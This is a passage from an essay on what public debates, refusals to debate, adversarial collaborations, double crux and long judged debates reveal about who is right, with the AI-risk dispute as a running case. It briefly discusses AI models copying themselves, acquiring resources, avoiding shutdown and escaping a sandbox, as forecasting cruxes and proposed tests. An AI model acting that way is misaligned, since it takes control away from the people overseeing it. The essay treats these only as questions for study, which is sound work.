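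Suppose that Gish and a biologist each have 45 minutes, and that Gish spends 15 of his making 60 false claims, at 15 seconds each. If each claim takes three minutes to correct, a biologist who spends all 45 minutes on corrections can answer only 15, leaving 45 unanswered and no time to present the evidence for evolution. A biologist who worked twice as fast would still leave 30 unanswered. Anyone who applied Goldman's test by counting unanswered points would favour Gish, although the count mostly reflects how he chose to spend his time.

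Scott proposed a different format, in which one side speaks for ten minutes on a single topic, the other replies for five, and the first gets two more minutes. Then they swap roles for the next topic. Five minutes would be too short to answer ten minutes of claims about everything from fossils to the Moon, but claims about one topic often share an answer. For example, a biologist who explains how geologists date rocks may answer several false claims about the Earth's age at once.

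According to Scott, the institute refused this narrower format every time. She inferred that it had a lot to lose, much as creationists did when scientists refused to debate. Her inference has somewhat better support, because the institute was eager to debate in other formats, so something about this one must have deterred it. But it may only have thought that a narrower debate would bore its audience.

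### Bill Nye accepts

In 2014 Bill Nye, a science educator known for his children's television programme, chose instead to debate Ken Ham, who believes that the Earth is about 6,000 years old, at Ham's Creation Museum in Kentucky. Windypundit's *How Bill Nye Debates Creationism* (2014) quotes Nye as saying he asked why there are no kangaroos in Laos if they left Noah's ark in Mesopotamia, how ice can contain 680,000 layers from successive summers and winters, and how a tree can be 9,500 years old.

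Nye had the same advantage as Gish, because he could ask each question in seconds and Ham would need minutes to give even a poor answer. A rapid list of points is therefore not a sign that the speaker is wrong. But Nye's questions were easier to judge than most of Gish's claims, because an untrained listener can see why 680,000 yearly layers are a problem for a 6,000-year-old Earth. Ham could dispute how scientists had counted the layers, but he would then have to explain how they were off by a factor of more than 100.

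### The 2007 vote on global warming

Climate scientists had a similar argument about debating after an event in New York on 14 March 2007. Intelligence Squared US held an Oxford-style debate on the motion "Global Warming Is Not a Crisis". The novelist Michael Crichton, the MIT meteorologist Richard Lindzen and the biogeographer Philip Stott argued for it. Three climate scientists opposed it: Brenda Ekwurzel, Richard Somerville and NASA's Gavin Schmidt. *The East Side Debate* gives the votes to two decimal places:

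| Vote | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the motion (not a crisis) | 29.88% | 46.22% | +16.34 |
| Against the motion (a crisis) | 57.32% | 42.22% | −15.10 |
| Undecided | 12.80% | 11.56% | −1.24 |

The moderator's announcement, which May (2021) quotes from the transcript, has the same figures in round numbers.

The audience moved towards the side whose speakers were more at odds with the scientific consensus. Lindzen said that carbon dioxide would have a trivial effect and that warming had stopped in 1998. But Antle (2007) reports in *Standing the Heat* that both sides mostly agreed that people affect the climate, and that Crichton said so in his opening statement. A spectator could therefore accept that people were warming the planet and still vote that the warming wasn't a crisis.

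The percentages also don't show that more people voted after the debate than before it. May gives the hall's capacity as 258, and the only totals up to 258 that produce the published percentages are 164 ballots before the debate and 225 after it. The number of people who thought global warming was a crisis therefore went from 94 to 95, while the number who thought it wasn't went from 49 to 104. At least 61 people voted only at the end. The debate persuaded many people if these late voters started with the same views as the first voters and it moved both groups equally, but it may have persuaded nobody if 55 of the 61 already agreed with Crichton's side.

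The next day, Gavin Schmidt wrote in *Adventures on the East Side* (2007) that Crichton had been extremely polished and Stott a bit like a revivalist preacher, and that "comparatively, we were pretty dull". He regretted telling the audience that one of the other side's arguments was meant to fool them, since nobody likes to hear that. He concluded that such debates were probably not worthwhile, whatever the outcome, because there was too little time to examine any disputed point and a speaker could make more spurious claims than anyone could rebut.

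One reader warned that complaints like these could look like sour grapes. More important for Ruth, Schmidt had expected Lindzen and Stott to drop their weaker claims in front of scientists who could challenge them, but he reported that they mostly made their usual arguments. Informed opponents may therefore deter bad arguments less than the formal models suggest. Still, the opposition was of some use, since by Schmidt's account Crichton later conceded that the claim about 1998 was lame.

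Urs Neu, who had just helped publish a report on climate change in Switzerland, commented under Schmidt's post that he knew many scientists who refused such debates. He thought it was much easier to confuse people than to convince them in a field full of uncertainties, and that audiences believed whoever they liked more or already agreed with.

The Munk Debates' vote on whether climate change was "mankind's defining crisis" also moved against the more worried side. Blue and Green Tomorrow's *Munk Debates* reports that support fell from 61% to 53%. In both debates the more worried side began with a majority, which makes it harder to gain votes.

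Antle suggested that the New York result might explain why people who warn about global warming avoid debates. He may be right that they expect to lose, but the reason could be that their case is weak or that the format suits their opponents, and the vote can't show which.

### Hotez and Kennedy

In June 2023 the podcaster Joe Rogan interviewed Robert F. Kennedy Jr., then running for president, who repeated his claim that routine vaccinations cause autism. Peter Hotez, a researcher who had helped develop a low-cost COVID-19 vaccine, criticised the interview. Rogan offered $100,000 to charity if Hotez would debate Kennedy on the show. TheWrap's *Joe Rogan Offers $100,000 to Leading Vaccine Researcher to Debate RFK Jr* reports that when Hotez declined, Elon Musk called him "afraid of a public debate". Others soon raised the offer to about $2 million. NPR's *Nobel Prize-nominated infectious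 disease doc targeted by anti-vaccine groups after refusing debate* (2023) describes the harassment, threats and public confrontations Hotez then faced.

Hotez gave two reasons for refusing in an American Medical Association interview, *Dr. Peter Hotez on the anti-science movement*. The first was that scientists settle questions through peer-reviewed papers and critical meetings, and don't typically debate them. The second was that he expected to "always be one behind debunking" if he debated Kennedy on a stage. The two had spoken by phone several times at the request of the US National Institutes of Health. Hotez says that whenever scientists ruled out one way vaccines might cause autism, Kennedy moved on to another: first a particular vaccine, then a preservative, then giving vaccines too close together.

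Ruth should give more weight to Hotez's second reason. The first would rule out nearly every public debate about science, including useful ones, and he acknowledged that there might be exceptions. The second depends on Kennedy's conduct, which she can partly check by comparing his statements over the years.

Rogan's offer had no time limit, so Hotez could have spent three minutes correcting each 15-second claim. But at that rate, half an hour of claims would take six hours to correct, and few listeners would stay for it. Hotez was willing to return to Rogan's show alone, according to Fox News' *Peter Hotez says he doesn't want to debate vaccines with Robert Kennedy*, so he wasn't avoiding Rogan's questions or audience.

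Some people who agreed with Hotez about vaccines thought he should have agreed to debate Kennedy. The Daily Beast's *Here's Why Legitimate Scientists Should Debate RFK Jr* makes that case, while quoting the broadcaster Mehdi Hasan's objection that debates between experts and cranks can only "elevate the cranks". That objection is strongest when the crank is obscure, but Kennedy was a presidential candidate who had just reached Rogan's large audience, and he became US health secretary in 2025. A debate with Hotez might have made him look more scientific, but it would have added little to his fame.

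### When a false claim goes unanswered

In six online experiments published in 2019, with 1,773 participants, the psychologists Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch tested the harm done by staying away from a debate. Five experiments were about vaccination and one was about climate change. Participants heard or read an interview with a speaker who denied the science. They then got either no reply or a reply from an advocate for science, who gave the facts, exposed the speaker's rhetorical technique, or did both.

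In one example, which uses a made-up disease, a Mr Miller says nobody should have to take the vaccine until it is 100% safe. A vaccine advocate can reply with facts about how laboratories check each batch, or point out that Miller is demanding the impossible, since not even aspirin is 100% safe.

Schmid and Betsch found that people's attitudes to vaccination or climate action suffered most when nobody replied to a science denier. A reply of any kind made attitudes more favourable by about half a standard deviation, roughly enough to move someone from the middle of the group to above 69% of it. Replying with facts and exposing the denier's misleading techniques both worked, and combining them had no clear extra benefit. There was no sign that replies backfired, even among people with little confidence in vaccines.

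However, in five of the six experiments, even when an advocate replied, people still tended to end up less favourable than they had been at the start. Schmid and Betsch therefore recommend that advocates take part if the discussion will go ahead anyway, but stay away if their absence would cancel it. Hotez's refusal prevented a joint debate but didn't keep Kennedy off the air. Kennedy had already spoken on Rogan's show without him, and his campaign said Rogan had invited him back.

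These experiments were easier for the advocate than a live debate would be, because the speaker who denied the science couldn't reply and didn't make a flood of claims. Schmid and Betsch also measured attitudes only immediately afterwards.

A more basic limitation for Ruth is that the researchers, unlike her, knew which speaker was right. The experiments don't show that exposing a technique helps only the speaker who is right. If Mireille demands proof that a superintelligent AI would be safe, Osman can accuse her of expecting the impossible, as the advocate accused Miller. Whether that accusation is fair depends on how dangerous the AI would be, which is what Mireille and Osman disagree about.

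### Challenges and refusals over AI risk

People on both sides of the AI risk dispute have challenged others to debate. Conjecture, where most staff expect advanced AI to be catastrophic by default, invites anyone to debate the company in *A standing offer for public debates on AI*. It argues that debates "spread truth by testing ideas and filtering out weaker arguments" and force people to be consistent over time or change their beliefs. On the other side, "effective accelerationists", who want faster technological progress and expect superintelligence to be good for humanity, invited Liron Shapira to debate them in September 2023. Shapira accepted, as Doom Debates' *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army* (2025) recounts.

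Outright refusals are harder to find. The clearest example is Steven Pinker's refusal to debate Scott Alexander in person. Alexander had agreed that such debates are bad for truth-seeking, so he had little basis for calling the refusal cowardice.

Yann LeCun has given a reason to think that debate is premature. *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* quotes him telling Max Tegmark that until somebody has a semi-credible design for the kind of AI under discussion, "we are discussing the sex of angels", a reference to a pointless theological dispute. But LeCun did not refuse to argue, since he was replying to Tegmark and also debated him in Toronto in 2023.

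The argument about sharing a stage with cranks has also come up among people worried about AI risk. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky accepted an offer of $10,000 to debate an anonymous "AI lab director" on Doom Debates, and the opponent interrupted, shouted and swore. *Please be serious* argues that accepting may have been a mistake, even if Yudkowsky seemed sane by comparison, because respected public figures choose carefully whom they appear with.

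An expert who doesn't answer a challenge hasn't necessarily refused to debate. *Bounty Available* offered AI ethicists up to $100 each to set out their arguments against worrying about extinction. It named four prominent researchers, including Melanie Mitchell and the linguist Emily Bender, but records a reply only from Émile Torres, who, according to the post, appears to think the risk is real. The lack of recorded replies from the others doesn't show that they had no arguments. Mitchell argued against the risk in front of a large audience in Toronto, and she may never have seen the offer or may not have wanted the $100.

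Critics can also respond without sharing a stage. After Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel on AI's existential threat with Max Tegmark and others, Bender and Hanna (2026) discussed it on their own podcast in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*. This counts as a refusal only if somebody had invited them to join the panel. But anyone who follows only one of the two programmes is like a judge in a consultancy, who hears only one side.

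### What Ruth can infer from a refusal

Suppose Osman turns down a debate with Mireille. He may know his case is weak, but he may instead be busy, bad on stage, worried about harassment or bound by his employer's rules, any of which could also be true of someone who is right. If experts who are wrong decline 60% of invitations and experts who are right decline 50%, his refusal raises the probability that he is wrong only from 50% to about 55%. If experts who are wrong are more eager to debate because they can't get attention in scientific journals, his refusal is slight evidence that he is right.

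Ruth can learn more from what Osman is willing to do instead. Scott appeared with creationists on radio and television, where she could interrupt, and Pinker answered Alexander in writing. If Osman declines a stage debate but answers Mireille's strongest objections in an article, Ruth loses little. If he also ignores written questions and refuses interviews with anyone who disagrees, a dislike of stage debates no longer explains his silence, though he may simply not care what the public thinks.

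Eagerness to debate is no better than refusal as evidence of who is right. Gish issued challenges throughout his career, and they showed only that he expected to benefit. A standing offer also takes little effort to make, and the person making it gains something even if nobody accepts, because they can say their opponents are afraid.

### Who is left on the stage

Refusals also affect the debates that take place. Suppose the best speakers on one side think debating is beneath them, so that side's usual representative has a skill deficit of 1 in the earlier model. If that side is right and the truth advantage is 0.5, its chance of winning falls from 62% to 38%. More debates won't correct this, because the same people will keep declining. Ruth might watch twenty debates, see the mistaken side win most of them, and never learn that the other side's best speakers had declined to take part.

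Experts who think that nobody can estimate the risk yet may rarely appear in debates, because they have less reason to spend an evening arguing about it than people who are certain of doom or safety. If they mostly decline, audiences will hear more certainty than experts in the field have. Money can also distort the choice of speakers. Yudkowsky debated an anonymous opponent because of a $10,000 payment, which is not evidence of the opponent's knowledge.

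Scott's point about time applies to AI as much as to evolution, so it gives experts on both sides a good reason to refuse a short, wide-ranging debate, but not a long debate on one narrow question.

The objection that a debate makes the two sides look like equals is much harder to apply to AI risk. Gould and Dawkins could say that a shared stage would misrepresent biology because biologists overwhelmingly agreed about evolution, and Ruth could confirm that agreement without understanding any biology. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) discusses giving each position as much weight as its evidence deserves, for example by inviting more speakers from the side with the scientific consensus. An organiser who tried this with AI risk would have to decide how many speakers each side deserved when surveys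 of researchers conflict and Turing Award winners disagree.

Putting two of those winners, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun, on the same stage did not misrepresent the field. An expert may still have good reason to refuse a particular opponent, such as one with a record of shouting or changing the subject. But if Osman refuses every worried researcher because he considers their view too absurd to deserve a platform, he is asking Ruth to take his word on the question she hoped the debate would help her answer.

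## Adversarial collaboration, double crux and long judged debates

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together to find or test what divides them, and publish the results jointly. An expert who refuses to debate an opponent in public may still agree to collaborate with one in this way.

### Designing a test with an opponent

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, suggest a procedure that works roughly like this:

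1. The opponents choose an arbiter they both trust, who controls the data and settles arguments about the design.
2. They agree on a first experiment. Each says in advance which results would change their mind, at least to some extent, and how they would interpret results they don't expect. The arbiter writes this down.
3. They run the experiment, having accepted beforehand that it will be inconclusive. Each side may then propose one more.
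4. They write a joint article. If they still disagree, each adds a separate discussion, and the arbiter limits its length. If one side stops cooperating, the arbiter can publish with the other.

The second step removes a serious fault of staged debates. Speakers in them rarely have to say what evidence would change their minds, so they can explain away whatever turns up later.

Barbara Mellers arbitrated between two other psychologists, Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman, who disagreed about what causes a famous error. People read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most then judge that she is more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people were judging how well Linda fitted a stereotype. Hertwig thought some of them took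 "bank tellers and active feminists" to mean everyone in either group, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". He proposed two clearer wordings. Both men expected "bank tellers who are feminists" to prevent the error, but Kahneman predicted that people would still make it with the other wording, which used "and are".

In the first experiment, different groups estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted each description. The average was 25 for bank tellers and 40 with the "and are" wording, as Kahneman had predicted. It was 35 with "who are", and both men had been wrong about that wording. Everyone had also estimated the number of high school teachers, and Hertwig proposed dropping this extra question. The error then vanished with Hertwig's wordings, which Kahneman called a complete surprise. Kahneman next proposed adding several extra questions, and the error came back.

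Hertwig conceded that ambiguity was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman conceded that some conditions stop people from relying on the stereotype. They still disagreed about why the extra questions mattered. According to FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, a 2021 replication reproduced the error with Linda but found no support for Hertwig's explanation. A reader in 2001 could learn from the joint article what the error depended on, but not which man had the better theory.

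The three psychologists presented the method as new, but an *Erratum* (2001) acknowledged that Edwin Locke had already used a similar method with Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, two researchers who disagreed.

Adversarial collaborations seldom convert anyone to their opponent's view. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, heard from 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 of these projects. About 34% said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said that neither had, and the rest gave a more complicated answer. None said that the results favoured the opponent, and five complained that the opponent hadn't changed enough. Yet 27 of the 29 said they would do it again, at least in the right circumstances, and most thought the work was better than their other research. All 29 had worked on projects that were published or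 close to publication, so scholars with the worst experiences are probably missing.

Opponents who have to agree on a test can also end up testing something other than their main disagreement. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from a joint project on rival theories of consciousness, warns that a test on which every theory makes a prediction may concern only a peripheral part of each theory. Opponents in the AI dispute can't test whether a superintelligent AI would escape human control, so they have to find a related claim that they can test.

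### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation, tried to find such tests. In 2022 it had already run a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting near-term events. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, compared with 3% for the median AI expert. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, didn't materially change either group's forecasts.

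Critics suggested that the participants hadn't engaged enough, or had never heard the strongest arguments for worrying. So in April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people and much more support. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well.

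The participants read background material, argued in an online forum and made forecasts. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other group. They had to summarise each other's views and then look for questions whose answers might change both their minds. Moderators stepped in when an exchange became combative.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
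| Median risk of existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Median chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Median chance of a very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Median year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap between the groups shrank by about five percentage points, but much of that may have had nothing to do with the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because of how governments and the public were reacting to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians were starting to take the risk seriously.

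The median sceptic spent more than 50 times as long on the project as a spectator spends at a 90-minute debate. Both groups could also summarise each other's best arguments well. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement. If they are right, Ruth can't assume that the side she disagrees with hasn't heard the arguments.

The study defined catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy for at least a million years. A participant who expected AI to take permanent control of a well-populated world would have had to answer "no". This may explain part of the gap, but not most of it, because the medians were still 1% and 32% when the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100.

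### What would change the forecasters' minds

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk. They focused on questions that could be answered by 2030. No single question accounted for much of the disagreement. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside a test.

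The forecasts of two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael, show how little even this question would help. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%. If testers found the abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake only to 0.22%, so they would disagree more. If testers didn't find them, Yael would come down to 19.4% and Blake would hardly move. Rosenberg and colleagues weighted these outcomes by a compromise between the two forecasts and estimated that the answer would close about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point.

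Even this depends on Blake's forecast. Yael thought there was a 31.5% chance that testers would find the abilities. Weighting Yael's two possible estimates by that probability gives an average of 22.9%, which is Yael's starting estimate. Nobody can consistently expect new evidence to lower their estimate on average, because they should then lower it now. Yael will tend to move towards Blake only if the finding is less likely than Yael thinks.

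For each group, the most informative question due to be answered by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If several leading alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant would lower their own to 6%, but the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs. Sceptics wanted demonstrations and doubted arguments with many steps, while the concerned group gave those arguments more weight and doubted that past technologies were a good guide to AI.

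Some popular debating points mattered little. Whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year or more until 2030 made no difference to the median participant in either group. A much larger boom, with the world economy growing by over 15% in one year before 2070, would raise the estimates of ten participants and lower those of eight. Some of the ten thought such a boom would show that AI had become dangerously powerful, while some of the eight thought it would show that people could control a powerful AI. A speaker who proved in a debate that the boom was coming might therefore raise some listeners' estimates and lower others'.

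The most useful finding for Ruth's vote may be that many sceptics were still worried. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing most of humanity. This suggests Ruth may not need to know which group is closer to the truth before deciding that the risk deserves attention, though it doesn't settle whether slowing AI down is the right response.

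The participants don't represent everyone in the dispute, because the institute chose people who disagreed strongly and were willing to cooperate. Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended some of the concerned participants. Most of the sceptics were forecasters, so the study doesn't show whether Yann LeCun would have changed his mind after 80 hours with Yoshua Bengio.

Some of the shorter-range forecasts have already proved wrong. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, about ten years before the superforecasters' date and five before the experts'. When the institute checked the tournament's early results in 2025, it found no clear link between accuracy on short-range questions and beliefs about extinction.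 Ruth therefore can't simply adopt the risk estimates of whoever has predicted recent progress best.

### Looking for a double crux

Two people can also look for cruxes in a single conversation. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Californian organisation that runs workshops on reasoning, developed a method called double crux. Sabien, in *Double Crux*, describes five steps:

1. Find a disagreement.
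2. Define the terms and make the disagreement specific.
3. Look for a double crux, a second claim on which the two people also disagree and which could change either person's mind about the first.
4. Imagine learning the answer, and check whether it really would change their minds.
5. Repeat with a deeper claim if necessary.

In a double crux, both people say which reason their view depends on, and they try to agree on the same if-then statements even if they still disagree about the "if". In an ordinary argument, someone who wants to win may hide their real reason among many others so that the opponent wastes time on the wrong ones. After the Munk Debate, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes had to work out the speakers' possible cruxes for himself.

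Suppose Mireille and Osman try this after their podcast. They start by making their disagreement specific. Mireille puts the chance that people will permanently lose control of AI by 2050 at 40%, and Osman puts it at 2%.

Mireille first suggests that the crux is whether anyone can read an AI's goals from its internal workings, because she would worry far less if they could. But this isn't a crux for Osman, who relies on limiting what an AI can do and wouldn't worry more if nobody could ever read its goals. Ruth now has an explanation other than ignorance for why he didn't respond to the point on the podcast.

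They next consider whether a well-built sandbox will hold an AI that is trying to escape. This looks like a double crux, so they design a test in which independent engineers build the best sandbox they can and the most capable models available in 2030 try to escape from it. Mireille thinks there is a 60% chance that a model will escape. If one does, she would raise her risk estimate to 50%, and if not, she would lower it to 25%. Osman puts the chance of an escape at 10%. He would raise his risk estimate to 10% if a model escaped, and otherwise lower it to about 1%.

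They now agree on what each result would mean, though the result might not bring their views closer. If the sandbox holds, the gap between them will fall from 38 points to about 24. If it fails, both will be more worried, but the gap will grow to 40.

Then they imagine reading the result. Mireille realises that if the sandbox held, she would say that the models of 2030 weren't capable enough to be a proper test, so her estimate would actually fall only to about 37%. She and Osman have found a deeper disagreement about how much anyone can learn from tests on today's models about much more capable ones. This resembles what divided the forecasters, and no obvious experiment would settle it. Ruth understands much better what the dispute depends on, but she still doesn't know who is right.

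There is little evidence that double crux works. Sabien writes that it has had some preliminary success but "has yet to receive formal study", and an earlier CFAR essay, also called *Double Crux*, calls its execution "somewhat in flux". A reader commenting on the earlier essay wondered whether finding a crux helps much, since people may benefit simply from having a goal other than winning. Researchers could test this by giving some pairs the full method and telling others only to stop trying to win. If the pairs discussed questions with known answers, researchers could also check whether reaching agreement brought the pairs closer to the truth.

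Double crux may suit colleagues better than public opponents. Dan, a CFAR staff member, listed disagreements where it should be especially useful, such as two founders deciding what their company should work on. The founders share a goal and have no audience to impress. Ruth and a friend also can't use it as a substitute for knowledge. A reader of Sabien's chapter describes people with no medical training who tried to find the crux of whether a surgeon was cutting correctly by examining their own beliefs, when they should have consulted a textbook.

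### Arguing in writing for weeks

Written exchanges remove the time limit that makes a Gish gallop work. One person publishes an argument, the other quotes it and replies, and they continue until they have nothing new to say.

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how AI would advance in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to improve itself might advance so quickly that a single project could overtake the rest of the world. Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations, which companies would buy, sell and copy, so that no project would get far ahead. The posts later filled a long book, but neither man persuaded the other.

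Yudkowsky and Hanson also hadn't agreed on what would count as evidence. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games. Yudkowsky thought this supported his side. Hanson replied that success at one board game was weak evidence about AI that could do everything. An arbiter who had recorded their predictions in 2008 could have shown whether either man was reinterpreting his position. Ruth can read the whole exchange and still not know which side the most relevant new evidence supports.

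A joint statement is easier to use. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor, who had found little middle ground with "AI 2027", joined several of its authors in publishing a list of shared views in the magazine *Asterisk*. Both sides expected AI to remain a normal technology until someone built "strong AGI", roughly a system that could do almost everything people can. They agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the near future. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself inside a company.

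Some of these are the kind of if-then statements that double crux is meant to produce. The two groups still disagreed about how soon strong AGI was likely to arrive, so Ruth can see that much of their dispute is about timing. She also has good reason to accept the shared points, just as she could accept what Osman conceded on the podcast. But LeCun and Marcus didn't sign the statement, and people can agree on a phrase such as "critical systems" but have different systems in mind.

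### A $100,000 debate about COVID-19

A long judged debate ends with a verdict, unlike a written exchange or a joint statement. Rootclaim held one on the origin of COVID-19. Rootclaim, founded by the Israeli entrepreneur Saar Wilf, uses probability calculations to weigh evidence on disputed questions. It had concluded that the virus probably escaped from a laboratory, and it offered to bet $100,000 that it could defend this conclusion. Peter Miller, who was not a professional virologist, accepted and argued that the virus had spread from animals at a market in Wuhan.

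The two sides agreed on two judges with scientific training, and each side staked $100,000 on the judges' decision. The debate took about 15 hours over three sessions, so the speakers could go through the early cases, the virus's genetics and the laboratory's work in detail. The judges also had written material and time to study it. In February 2024, both decided for Miller and published their reasons.

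This format avoids several faults of a public vote. The judges had to hear everything, debaters couldn't win by having many friends in the hall, and anyone could examine the judges' reasoning. A speaker who relied on a few quick false claims would have to defend them for hours.

Rootclaim rejected the verdict. It argued that the judges had greatly overestimated how strongly the early cases at the market pointed to an animal source, because a crowded market is a likely place for an outbreak to become visible wherever the virus came from. It also objected that a live debate favoured Miller, who could recall many details that nobody had time to check. The first objection is about how to calculate a probability, so readers can examine it in the judges' written reasons. The second concerns debating skill, and the debate's 15-hour length may have made that problem worse by rewarding stamina and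 memory.

In the earlier model, long sessions and careful judges might raise the truth advantage from 0.5 to 1.5. If Ruth considers skill gaps of −2, 0 and 2 equally likely, a win would then raise her probability that the winner is right from 50% to 72%, compared with 58% for an ordinary debate. The 1.5 is only a guess, because nobody has measured how much length helps. A second judge, like a larger audience, adds less than a second debate would.

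The money shows that Wilf and Miller were confident, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because each was betting on what the judges would decide, which rewards persuasion whether or not it leads to the truth. Both also chose to take part, and someone with a sound case but a poor memory might have stayed away. Scientists and governments still disagree about the origin of COVID-19, so nobody can check whether the judges were right.

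A similar contest about AI would need judges whom both sides trusted, and they would be hard to find if each side mainly trusts people who already reason the way it does. It would also need a narrower motion than extinction, perhaps about whether current models can escape a well-built sandbox. A verdict on that could be quite reliable and still leave Mireille and Osman disagreeing almost as much as before.

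### What a stage still offers

Few people will watch 15 hours of argument about viral genetics or read a long report on conditional forecasts. Most will hear only who won or a journalist's interpretation, so they will miss the details that made the longer method better. A staged debate takes one evening. It can introduce thousands of people to a disagreement they didn't know existed, and some may go on to read more.

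Speakers on a stage also have to answer immediately and without help, while a letter writer can skip an awkward question. Dean Ball conceded to Max Tegmark on the spot that lawsuits wouldn't help after an extinction. He might have conceded it in writing too, but an audience notices when a speaker avoids a direct question, and the opponent can ask it again.

People also occasionally change their minds in public. In Doom Debates' *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End* (2025), a student named Liam Robins began a recorded conversation with a 3% estimate of the risk and raised it as he went along. This is weak evidence for the format, because one student moved towards the view of a host who had argued the subject many times. But listeners could at least hear which arguments came before the change, which a vote total doesn't show.

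Organisers could combine the methods. Mellers and colleagues wanted scientific meetings to give opponents who had worked together time to present their joint findings. Before an event on AI risk, two experts might publish the points they agree on, their best double crux and the results that would change their estimates. They could then spend the whole evening cross-examining each other about that crux. Ruth would hear less about killer robots and the history of turbojets. If either speaker later explained away an unwelcome result, she could check whether they had said beforehand that it would change their estimate.
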